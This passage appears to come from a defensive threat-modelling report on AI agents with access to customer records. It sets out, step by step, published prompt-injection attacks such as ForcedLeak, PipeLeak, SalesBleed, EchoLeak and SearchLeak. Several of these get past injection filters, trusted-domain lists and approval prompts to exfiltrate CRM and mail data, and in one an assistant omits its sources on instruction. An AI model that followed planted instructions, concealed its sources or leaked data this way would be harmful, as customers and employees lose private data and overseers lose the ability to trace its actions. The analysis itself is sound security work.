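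The OWASP list doesn't identify who is attacking or what they want. Its entries mostly describe ways for things to go wrong, and one entry can serve several objectives. For example, an attacker could misuse tools to steal or delete data. An employee who asks an agent for salaries has no separate entry and fits best under identity and privilege abuse. Ordinary mistakes are split between cascading failures and rogue agents. OWASP also publishes a longer companion, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which takes a threat-modelling approach and suits this work better than a ranked list.

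MITRE's ATLAS is more detailed. It divides attacks into 16 tactics, such as credential access and exfiltration, with specific techniques under each. One technique is moving data out through an agent's tools, which can include updating CRM records. Pellworth's inventory may therefore be wrong to list the CRM connector as unable to send anything. If customers can see their own records in an online portal, the agent could write stolen data into one of those records, and an attacker could read it there.

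ATLAS also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE grades data theft and data destruction through an agent's tools as realized, but planting prompts through public-facing applications only as demonstrated. The grades are a useful but incomplete guide to priorities. MITRE also grades the use of stolen application tokens as demonstrated, although the Drift thieves used tokens belonging to an AI chatbot. Those tokens opened Salesforce accounts, not an AI system, which may explain the grade.

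The descriptions of all 16 ATLAS tactics begin with the words "The adversary is", so the catalogue excludes mistakes and the agent's own goals. Extortion is not listed as a technique and appears only in the definition of financial harm, as "pressure" to hand over money. ATLAS refers readers to ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue, for the ordinary parts of an intrusion. ATT&CK now partly overlaps with ATLAS because its October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added techniques focused on AI.

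Comparisons between these catalogues go out of date quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a move to monthly releases. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rated ATLAS as having no coverage of multiple agents and tools. This was too harsh even in December 2025, because ATLAS had included techniques for agents' tools since at least September. Cisco was also comparing ATLAS with its own framework, which it rated as covering everything.

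### Common errors

The most common error is to list techniques as if they were objectives. Chang and colleagues rightly define an objective as the "why" of an attack and a technique as the "how", but the first of their 19 objectives is goal hijacking, which few attackers want for its own sake. They want the customer list or the refund. If Pellworth wrote "goal hijacking" in its table and then bought a good filter for planted instructions, it might consider the threat dealt with, while a thief with a stolen token could still take the customer list.

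*ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on company agents, sorts 17 techniques under five tactics. Classifying attacks by technique makes sense for detection, because monitoring software can observe a technique but usually not the objective. A company estimating its losses needs to know the objective, since a prompt injection causes no loss until someone uses it.

Another error is to model only outsiders. Dehghantanha includes insiders but mostly considers their mistakes, and briefly mentions that an insider could deliberately switch off logging. This is reasonable in a survey of technical attacks, but a company that copied the survey's scope would miss much of its own risk. In Pellworth's table, 18 of the 32 remaining cells belong to employees, customers or the agent itself.

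## Tracing attacks that enter through customer records and support tickets

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first action to the company's loss. Pellworth's table lists exfiltration through an email or ticket reply as a possible result of planted text, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work. To find out, Pellworth has to write down each step and what must be true for it to succeed. If any step is impossible, that path won't work, although a similar one might.

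Since mid-2025, security researchers have published several complete attack paths through customer records and support tickets. The best documented are demonstrations they ran in test systems. Over the same period, thieves took customer data from hundreds of companies, but they used stolen access tokens rather than planted text.

### ForcedLeak: from a web form to an outside server

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on July 28, 2025 and published it that September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected any company using Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, with a feature named Web-to-Lead switched on. Web-to-Lead puts a form on the company's public website and saves each visitor's answers in the CRM system as a lead, meaning a possible customer. The attack had five steps:

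1. **Web form.** The attacker fills in the form like any other visitor, but puts an instruction to the agent in the description field. That field accepts up to 42,000 characters, so there is plenty of room.
2. **Stored lead.** Salesforce saves the text as an ordinary record. Nothing else happens yet.
3. **Employee query.** Some time later an employee asks the agent to look at the lead.
4. **Agent lookup.** The agent reads the description, takes the instruction as part of its task and looks up other CRM records.
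5. **Outbound request.** The agent's answer includes an image whose web address contains the data, which leaves when the employee's screen tries to load the image.

The attacker controls only the first step and then has to wait for an employee to ask about that particular lead. Sales staff read new leads as part of their job, so the wait would probably be short. The employee does nothing unusual and doesn't have to click on anything.

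The last step should have failed because Salesforce restricted which sites its pages could load images from. But Noma's researchers found that the registration of one approved domain had expired, and they bought the domain for about five dollars, which put their server on Salesforce's list of trusted sites.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and released patches that "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs," according to a spokesperson quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The Hacker News reported that Salesforce presented this as a safeguard for use after an injection has succeeded. The patches therefore blocked step 5 but left the first four steps unchanged, so an outsider could still write to the CRM system and an agent might still follow what they wrote. That was a reasonable choice, since nobody has a dependable fix for step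 4, but the next attacker needed only to find another way to send the data out.

ForcedLeak's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 measures how bad the flaw would be if someone exploited it, not whether anyone did. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes an attack that Noma's researchers identified and that "could have been used", although the headline suggests a real theft.

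### Capsule Security: the same form, with email as the way out

Capsule Security published two more attacks on April 15, 2026, the day it announced its first round of funding. One of them, PipeLeak, targets Agentforce and begins like ForcedLeak. An attacker puts an instruction in a public lead form, and an employee later asks the agent about the lead. CSO Online (2026) reported that in Capsule's demonstration, the agent then used one of its own functions to retrieve CRM data and emailed the data to an outside address. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses did not stop this because the agent had permission to send email.

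The amount of data matters as much as the route. Capsule's researchers got the agent to send lead records in bulk and found no limit on how many it would send. "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM," Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection*, 2026). Paz has a product to sell, and a test system may hold far fewer records than a real one. Still, a single form submission was enough to cause the theft, and the employee who set it off saw no sign that data had left.

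Salesforce recommended that a person approve such actions. Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is hardly an agent. This objection has some force at Pellworth, where nobody is awake to approve the replies the agent sends at night. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said after VentureBeat published its article that it had fixed the specific scenario and that the agent's emails now needed human confirmation by default. At the time of publication, Salesforce had not given PipeLeak a CVE number, which identifies a software flaw in a public catalogue, so a security team that learns about flaws from that catalogue would have missed it.

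Capsule's other attack, ShareLeak, targeted Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker enters text formatted to resemble a system message in the comment field of a public SharePoint form. In Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and sent it out through Outlook.

Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. The data loss prevention software did not react because the agent was using an authorized Outlook action. Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026 and gave it a CVE number.

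Accounts differ on whether anyone has used these two attacks outside testing. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that attackers exploited the flaws in practice. However, that statement is a machine-generated label, and VentureBeat and CSO Online describe only Capsule's own tests, so Pellworth should count both attacks as demonstrations.

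### SalesBleed: data in a domain-name lookup

By the summer of 2026, Salesforce had restricted the web addresses in an agent's output and required a person to review its emails before they were sent. Zenity Labs, Zenity's research arm, still got data out with SalesBleed, which it reported to Salesforce on June 1 and published on September 24.

The attack again entered through Web-to-Lead and again required an employee to ask Agentforce about the lead. This time, it exploited a flaw in the check on web addresses. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an address on the attacker's domain could pass. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the route as exfiltration through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website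 names into numerical server addresses.

A DNS lookup can itself carry stolen data. Before a computer loads an image, it looks up the address of the server named in the link, and that query eventually reaches a name server run by the domain's owner. If the agent has put a company name and a deal size at the front of the server's name, the owner can read both in the query, even if something later stops the image from loading.

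This may explain an odd result Antipov reports. Agentforce could send out the request containing the data and then display a notice that security policy had blocked the content. An employee who saw that notice would reasonably conclude that the safeguard had worked.

Zenity also found a route through Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. Slack fetches information about any link in a message to build a preview, so a link containing CRM data sends the data out as soon as it appears in a channel. Agentforce could also reply in a Slack thread without asking anyone or showing who had started the action. An outsider could use this to send employees phishing messages under the name of the company's own agent. Phishing moves the attack from theft to gaining further access, which is a separate row in Pellworth's table.

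The planted lead also stays in the CRM system, so the instruction has another chance to work each time someone asks the agent about that lead. Even an instruction that succeeds one time in ten may eventually work if the attacker waits.

Sources differ slightly on how much data was at risk. Antipov describes the agent's access as limited to what the employee could see. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, emphasizes the agent's permissions, which in Zenity's test covered both leads and customer accounts. Poireault quotes Zenity's warning that the instruction could have been written to retrieve anything the agent's query tool could reach. By all three accounts, the attacker got much more than the record they had written.

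Salesforce fixed the address check in mid-August. By August 20, Slack posts had begun to show who was responsible for them, and on September 21 Zenity confirmed that the whole attack chain no longer worked. The Japanese account found no CVE number and no sign in public sources that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real theft.

### A customer-service agent with no employee in the path

All of the Salesforce attacks require an employee to ask about the planted record. Attacks on an agent that answers customers without supervision don't need that step, so an earlier Zenity demonstration, from 2025, is closer to Pellworth's situation.

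Microsoft had publicized a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Copilot Studio. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an agent that deals with customers on its own and searches internal knowledge bases and data systems for answers. Zenity built a replica and emailed it an instruction. The replica replied to the sender with customer data from Salesforce. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025), whose author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' claims, nevertheless called the report sobering.

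The attack path has three steps: an email arrives, the agent looks up records, and the agent replies. A customer-service agent is supposed to reply to the person who wrote in, so a filter has no suspicious web address or unfamiliar recipient to catch. Zenity ran the attack on its own replica of McKinsey's agent, so McKinsey's customers lost no data.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the researchers' instructions stopped working after the fix. The researchers concluded from further testing that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognize injected instructions before they reach the agent. They doubted that this made such agents safe, because a filter may miss the same request in different words.

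The fixes for these attacks therefore worked at different points on the path:

| Attack | How the data left in the test | What the fix changed | What the fix left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Image on an expired but trusted domain | Agents' output can go only to trusted web addresses | Email |
| PipeLeak | Email from the agent | A person confirms the agent's emails by default | Image links and Slack posts |
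| SalesBleed | Image link or Slack preview | Corrected address check; confirmation of Slack posts | Any route the company adds later |
| Copilot Studio customer service | Reply to the attacker's email | A filter for known injected instructions | The reply itself, for instructions the filter misses |

Salesforce mostly blocked the routes by which data could leave. Such a block works however the attacker words the instruction, but it covers only one route at a time, and Salesforce needed three rounds of fixes in about a year. Microsoft's filter covers every route, but only when it recognizes the text as an attack. None of the fixes stopped outsiders from writing text that the agent reads. A company could prevent that only by giving up web forms and customer email, which few would do.

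The label "patched" is therefore too vague for a threat model. Pellworth should record which step of the attack path a patch blocked, then check whether its own agent has another way to complete the path.

### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

Tickets can also carry an attack from one employee to another. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, demonstrated this on the Now Assist AI agents in ServiceNow's ticketing system. The attacker had an account with few permissions, and so was more like a malicious insider than an outsider submitting a web form.

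An attacker opens a ServiceNow ticket and writes an instruction in one of its fields. An administrator later asks an agent to do something routine with the ticket, such as categorize it. That agent has no tool for opening other tickets, but the instruction tells it to get help, and ServiceNow lets agents find and call one another. The first agent recruits a second one that can read and change records. The second agent opens a ticket that the attacker isn't allowed to see and copies its contents into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker can read them. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the planted text influences the second agent through the first.

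Three default settings made the attack possible. ServiceNow's default language model supported agent discovery, newly published agents automatically joined the same team, and each was discoverable by its teammates. A company that accepted the defaults could have such a team without deciding to create one.

The default that an agent runs with the permissions of whoever started it supplied the rest. In the notation of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, where R is the set of permitted pairs,

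(attacker, restricted ticket) ∉ R but (administrator, restricted ticket) ∈ R.

ServiceNow's access check correctly allowed the request because the administrator had permission to access the restricted ticket. The check did not consider who had written the instruction, which is the weakness of delegated access when the user has broad permissions. The attack worked even though AppOmni had ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on during the test.

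ServiceNow answered that the behavior was intended and revised its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Each step in the process is reasonable on its own, since customers want agents that can pass work to one another, and an agent working for an administrator should be able to open what the administrator can open. Costello agreed that the result was expected under the default settings and not a bug in the AI, which is why he found it alarming. He was concerned with what an attacker could do by combining the components, which ServiceNow had judged separately, each by its own rules.

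Customers will not receive a patch, so each company has to find the settings and decide which agents may call which. An agent's inventory has to include the tools of every agent it can call, as with the agent that could trigger a payment through a finance agent. AppOmni reported no real theft by this method.

In January 2026 AppOmni described BodySnatcher, a later ServiceNow flaw that required no planted text. An attacker who knew only an employee's email address could pass as that employee to ServiceNow's chat service and run AI agents in the employee's name. The service used the same secret key for all customers and required only an email address to link an outside user to an account. An attacker who impersonated an administrator could have an agent create a new account with full permissions. ServiceNow had fixed the flaw at the end of October 2025 and knew of no exploitation. A filter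 for injected instructions would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker's instructions reached the agent as ordinary requests from its user.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest theft connected with an AI agent's access to customer records also did not involve deceiving a language model. Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a company's website and passes their details to the company's CRM system. To do this, Drift held a token for each customer's Salesforce account, issued through OAuth, a standard way to let one program use another without a password.

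According to Mandiant, the Google incident response firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. From August 8 to August 18, they used those tokens to query one Salesforce account after another. Google's analysts estimated that more than 700 organizations may have been affected.

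The thieves copied records, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then searched the text for secrets. Google's analysts saw them looking for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service, and tokens for Snowflake, which stores large databases for businesses.

According to Cloudflare, the intruder spent several days finding out how the company's Salesforce account was organized and how many cases it held, then copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The intruder deleted the job that had copied the text, but Salesforce's logs still had a record of it, which Cloudflare used to reconstruct the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, after the copying was over.

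The theft has fewer uncertain steps than ForcedLeak. It doesn't depend on an employee asking about a lead or a model misreading a record. The query itself returns the data, so the attacker needs no separate way to get it out. But the thieves first had to break into a software company and find the tokens, which is much harder than filling in a web form. The tokens then gave them access to hundreds of companies at once.

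Thieves have kept using this approach. Antipov recalls a late-2025 compromise of the connections that Gainsight, another Salesforce partner, held to its customers' data. The intruder at Klue also reached customers' Salesforce data through OAuth connections, and Millward names the security companies Huntress and Tanium among those affected. Microsoft describes campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that abused trusted OAuth connections to systems such as Salesforce. In some cases the attackers entered through a supplier, and in others they phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a connection, which gave the attackers a valid token without a break-in.

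Planted text may still be dangerous, even though the public record so far contains only demonstrations of it. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because one like PipeLeak would leave the employee with nothing to report, and the logs would show an agent sending an email it was allowed to send. Thieves who can get a working token also have little reason to try a less certain attack through a language model. But stolen tokens have already caused real losses, so a company that spent its whole budget on prompt injection would be preparing for the less proven threat.

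### Tracing both paths at Pellworth

Pellworth's agent is open to a version of each attack:

| Step | Planted ticket | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anyone with an email address writes a ticket | A thief finds the service account's token at Pellworth or at a supplier |
| Trigger | The agent picks up the ticket by itself | None needed |
| Lookup | The model has to follow the instruction | The thief queries the CRM system directly |
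| Way out | Ticket reply or email | The answer to the query |
| Traces | The ticket, the agent's log and the sent message | CRM queries under the agent's name |

The planted ticket attack takes fewer steps than any of the Salesforce demonstrations. The agent works through tickets without an employee's request, and it replies to the ticket's author, who is the attacker. Even if Pellworth adopted all three of Salesforce's fixes to web links, emails and Slack posts, this path would stay open because the data would leave in an ordinary ticket reply.

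The size of a reply limits the loss. If Pellworth's ticketing system accepts replies of up to 20,000 characters and one contact takes up 100, a reply can hold 200 contacts, and an attacker would need 2,000 replies to get all 400,000. At one reply per ticket, that means 2,000 tickets, or two thirds of the normal weekly volume, and somebody would probably notice. But an attacker could spread the tickets over months, and stealing a single password takes only one reply.

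The email connector doesn't have that limit, because it can send to any address and isn't tied to a ticket. One planted instruction could in principle trigger all 2,000 messages. It is uncertain whether the model would keep going that long, though Capsule's agent apparently did not stop on its own. Pellworth should worry more about email for bulk theft and about ticket replies for theft of passwords and keys.

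The stolen token has no such limits and works in the CRM system until someone revokes it. A thief could copy the 400,000 contacts in one session, and the queries would appear under the agent's name.

The Drift victims' tokens were stolen from a supplier's cloud environment, which the victims could neither inspect nor monitor. Pellworth's inventory records how long each permission lasts but not where the token is stored. It needs another column for the storage location, the company that holds the token, and the person at Pellworth who can revoke it.

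## Tracing attacks through internal documents and enterprise search

Pellworth's agent reads every ticket that arrives, but it reads an internal document only when a search returns it. An attacker who plants text in the document store therefore has to get it into the search results. Enterprise search makes this fairly easy because it covers a company's files, mail and messages together.

### How enterprise search supplies an agent

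According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot first builds an index, a version of the company's text arranged for quick lookup. The index covers SharePoint files, each user's mailbox and anything connectors import from other systems. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.

When an employee asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and looks for the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

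similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Microsoft's example is a search for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search can find that email even if the colleague wrote "amazed" and never used the word "praised".

The software returns a passage only if the employee has permission to open it. Permissions copied from connected systems can lag behind the originals. Microsoft warns that a change may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot, although it announced more frequent updates in *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025).

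The software then adds the passages to the prompt, next to the employee's question, so company text and outsiders' text end up together, as in the help-desk example. Copilot Search can also draw on web content, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025).

The permission check covers who may read a passage, regardless of who wrote it. A stranger's email passes because employees may read their own mail, and a supplier's file passes for everyone who can open its folder. If someone has shared that folder with the whole company, the file can end up in any employee's prompt.

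### Where outside text enters

Email is the easiest route for an attacker, who needs only an address. Attackers can also use shared files, since suppliers send contracts, applicants send CVs, and employees save both. Microsoft (2026) describes a third route, a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions that Google's Gemini assistant took in while answering innocuous questions. A plain text file is enough for an attack, as Microsoft (2025) points out in an account of its own defenses. An attacker can hide the instruction from human readers by writing it in white on a white background.

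Links work differently because the attacker writes the user's question. Most major AI assistants accept links that contain a prompt, and clicking one opens the assistant with that prompt filled in. Companies already use this method for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, many of them behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. The prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, but they didn't steal anything.

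Text planted in an email or a file must also resemble a question that somebody will ask. A passage about parental leave will turn up mostly in answers about parental leave. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, got around this with what they called "RAG spraying". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds search results to a model's prompt. The researchers wrote one long email in sections, each with a heading on a different subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same hidden instruction. Search software typically cuts long texts into pieces and gives each piece its own vector, so a single email could match many unrelated questions.

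The researchers also tested a subtler version on an OpenAI model that produces vectors. Replacing a few characters, such as "s" with "5", could lower a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, below the model's score for the similarity between "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science". They expected a language model to still read the altered text easily. They did not try this version on Copilot because Microsoft doesn't disclose how Copilot makes its vectors, and the plain headings already worked.

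Suppose Pellworth's staff ask the agent 500 questions a day, and a supplier's file contains one planted passage that the search returns for one question in 1,000. The agent will read it about once every two days. If the file has 20 such passages on different subjects, the agent will read one of them about ten times a day.

### EchoLeak

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published on June 11. Aim's researchers had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to Fortune (2025). They needed to get past four safeguards:

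1. **The injection filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers addressed the email to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. **Link removal.** Copilot deleted outside links from its answers. It missed a less common format in which the address appears on a separate line from the link text.
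3. **The list of trusted sites.** The researchers had Copilot's answer include an image whose address contained the stolen data, as in ForcedLeak. The employee's browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any page it was given. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.
4. **Source references.** Copilot normally names the messages it has used. The email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

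The researchers classed EchoLeak as "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. Fortune's account leaves out this step and describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background and following the instruction.

The employee's questions also limited what the attacker could steal. The planted instruction told Copilot to take the most sensitive information already in its prompt, which included earlier messages in the conversation and any files the search had returned. The attacker might have learned the price of an acquisition from an employee working on it, but would have learned little from one who asked about the canteen.

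Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in use. They also report that nobody exploited it outside research, so the theft was only a demonstration. Willison (2025) found it less novel, describing it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. It was newer in that the victim neither clicked a link nor pointed the assistant at a malicious file.

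### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the data security vendor Varonis got data out of the same product by a different route, using three linked flaws described in *SearchLeak* (published June 15, 2026).

The first was in the address of Copilot's search page, which could include a search query so that a link opened the page with results ready. Copilot treated any text there as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

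The second flaw was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft's software wrapped Copilot's answers in a marker that makes the browser display code as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed each answer as it arrived, so it processed the image tag and requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

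The browser still accepted images only from trusted domains, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can look up a picture from its web address. The attacker's image tag pointed to Bing and included an address on the attacker's server that contained the email title. When Bing's servers requested the picture from that address, they sent the title to the attacker. This third flaw is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request.

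Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three flaws. The first let the attacker put an image tag into the answer, the second kept the tag working long enough to be useful, and the third let the data get past the list of trusted domains.

Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so the attacker could reach the employee's mail, calendar and meeting notes, and any SharePoint or OneDrive file that the employee could open and Copilot had indexed. The published demonstration took only the subject line of one email, but that can be enough to get into an account, because many services put login codes there. An attacker who already has the password could start a login, wait for the code to arrive and read it.

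The link looked safe because it led to a real Microsoft page. Email filters mostly judge a link by its domain, and companies train their staff to do the same. The malicious part was in the long string of characters after the domain, which legitimate links often have too. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* makes the same point about the trusted-domain list, which worked as designed when it let the browser contact Bing.

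This attack also shows a limit of marking untrusted text. A company can label a supplier's file as external, but Copilot received the link's text as if the employee had typed it, so there would have been nothing to label.

### Why the severity scores disagreed

Microsoft's June 4 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak "critical" on Microsoft's own scale but gives it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Four days later, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high).

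The change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page on the tracking site cvefeed, shows that the two scores differ in one answer. Microsoft recorded that the attack required an action by the user, and the database's analysts recorded that it did not. With the other answers fixed, the CVSS formula becomes

score = 3.60 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U),

where U is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 otherwise. The totals are 6.43 and 7.48, and CVSS rounds up, which gives 6.5 and 7.5.

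Microsoft's answer fits the attack better, since somebody had to click the link. The analysts may have had little information. Microsoft's one-sentence description mentions command injection but not a link, and Varonis didn't publish its account until a week after the database's score. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), generated from the same information, describes a hypothetical attack that begins with a poisoned email or document. The Next Web reported that both bodies gave 6.5, but the change history contradicts this.

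The difference between the two scores matters to Pellworth only if it has a rule such as patching everything above 7 first. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw for all customers when it published the advisory, so they had nothing to install regardless of the score.

### Google and Notion

Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak, also found a similar attack, GeminiJack, on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies. The attacker shares a document with someone at the company, or sends an email or calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes Noma's example, a planted document about budgets. When an employee asks for the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the document and follows the instruction in it to search for words such as "salary" or "API key". The employee gets the budgets, and an image address in the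 answer carries the other results to the attacker.

GeminiJack would have exposed more than EchoLeak in one respect, because the attacker chose what to search for and the loss did not depend on what the employee had asked about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems, and fully separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's research lead said Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the attack path the fix closed.

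PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a flaw that made user approval ineffective in Notion, which makes software for shared documents. A recruiter uploaded a CV and asked the assistant to update a hiring document. The CV contained instructions in tiny white text to collect everything in the hiring document and insert an image whose address contained the collected text. Notion asked the recruiter whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, and the browser had already requested the image. The data, which included salary expectations and comments on candidates, was therefore sent regardless of the recruiter's answer.

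PromptArmor, a security company, reported this to Notion on December 24, 2025, through HackerOne, a service that sorts vulnerability reports for vendors. HackerOne closed the report as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on January 7. Notion first saw the report then and deployed a fix that night.

### What recurs

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | GeminiJack | Notion AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
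| Entry point | Email | Link containing a prompt | Document, email or invitation | CV |
| User action needed | Ask a question that retrieves the email | Click the link | Run an ordinary search | Ask for help with the CV |
| Data reached | Whatever was in Copilot's prompt | Mail, calendar and files open to the employee | Connected mail, calendars and documents | The hiring document |
| Exit route | Image, through Teams | Image, through Bing | Image | Image |
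| Fix | Removed the link format and images from outside content | On Microsoft's servers, details unpublished | Changed the link between Gemini and search | Corrected how the assistant edits documents |
| Evidence of exploitation | None; Microsoft confirmed no customers affected | None; Microsoft's advisory lists "No" | None reported | None reported |

All four attacks brought an outsider's text into the same prompt as private data and sent the data out in an image URL. The permission checks correctly allowed access each time, because the employee was entitled to see the data.

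EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used a trusted service as a relay, as did an attack on the email program Superhuman that Willison described in January 2026. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form saves whatever data arrives in its address. SearchLeak also got past a safeguard that ran too late, as did the Notion attack.

Each mistake was specific to one product. Copilot failed to catch that link format, and Notion saved edits before asking the user. Engineers at one company could not have found the other's mistake by reading their own code.

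The evidence on exploitation is consistent but limited. In three of the cases it comes from the vendor or the researchers, and, as with PipeLeak, a victim might not have noticed a theft. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies the Google case as a hazard, meaning harm was plausible but nobody reported any.

### A bug to patch or a property of the design

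The case for calling these bugs is that every attack chain failed once the vendor removed one step. Microsoft argues in its account of its defenses that prompt injection is a vulnerability only when it has a security impact such as data theft. Blocking a route by which data can leave can provide a guarantee that a filter cannot. Most of the flaws that let the data out were also of kinds programmers have known about for many years, such as race conditions and request forgery. On this view, a vendor that keeps blocking these routes will eventually block them all, and the injections that still get through will only spoil an answer.

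The record so far partly supports this view. Vendors fixed all four flaws without any known theft. But Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it looks beyond each reported flaw to the whole class, which in this case was image exits. Ravia had just published Copilot's list of trusted image domains, which included Bing, and SearchLeak used Bing eleven months later. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported another exit from Copilot in 2025, through its preview of web code.

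Varonis had already used SearchLeak's entry point, a link containing a prompt, against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack named Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance reported at the time that enterprise customers were not affected. That was true of Reprompt, but the same method could also be used against enterprise customers. In August 2026 Microsoft patched the consumer version again, after Varonis' *CoSnitch* showed another attack that started from a link.

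Those who blame the design argue that the product's purpose makes it vulnerable. An assistant that searches a company's data has to read text from outsiders, because outsiders write much of what employees need to know. It also has to read private data and show its answer somewhere. Schneier (2025), in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, lists Willison's three dangerous conditions and remarks that they are "basically the point of AI agents." Ravia attributes EchoLeak to general design flaws and describes Copilot as what amounts to a confused deputy. Microsoft comes close to this view when it calls injection "an inherent risk" of current language models and advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed.

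The strongest evidence for this reading is that Microsoft, Google and Notion wrote separate products and ended up with the same path. A mistake that all three made is more likely to come from what they were building than from their programmers. The Next Web overstates the pattern by counting EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, since EchoLeak was disclosed a year before SearchLeak. SearchLeak is the weakest of the four examples, because Microsoft could have kept the search page and asked the user before running prompts from links.

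On balance, the design explanation is right about how outsiders' text reaches private data, and the bug explanation is right about how that data then gets out. Outsiders' text will keep reaching prompts that contain private data for as long as companies want assistants that read both. Reddy and Gujral propose never placing the two together, but accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. The routes by which data leaves are ordinary defects worth patching. A threat model should record each of these patches as closing one route, as it does for the ForcedLeak and SalesBleed patches.

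Pellworth's agent does not read mail or calendars, so an attacker would have to use a file, such as a supplier's price list that the agent retrieves at night to answer a pricing ticket. In the Microsoft and Google cases, the attacker could get only what the employee asking the question was allowed to see. Pellworth's service account has no such limit. If a vendor patched image links, an attacker could still send data out through the email connector.

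## Tracing harm that needs no outside attacker

In the 18 cells of Pellworth's table that cover employees, customers and the agent itself, harm can occur without planted text or a stolen token. Few of these cells have a published attack path like ForcedLeak's, because there is often no software flaw for a researcher to report. The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and staged experiments, plus a few real incidents.

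### Employees who ask for too much

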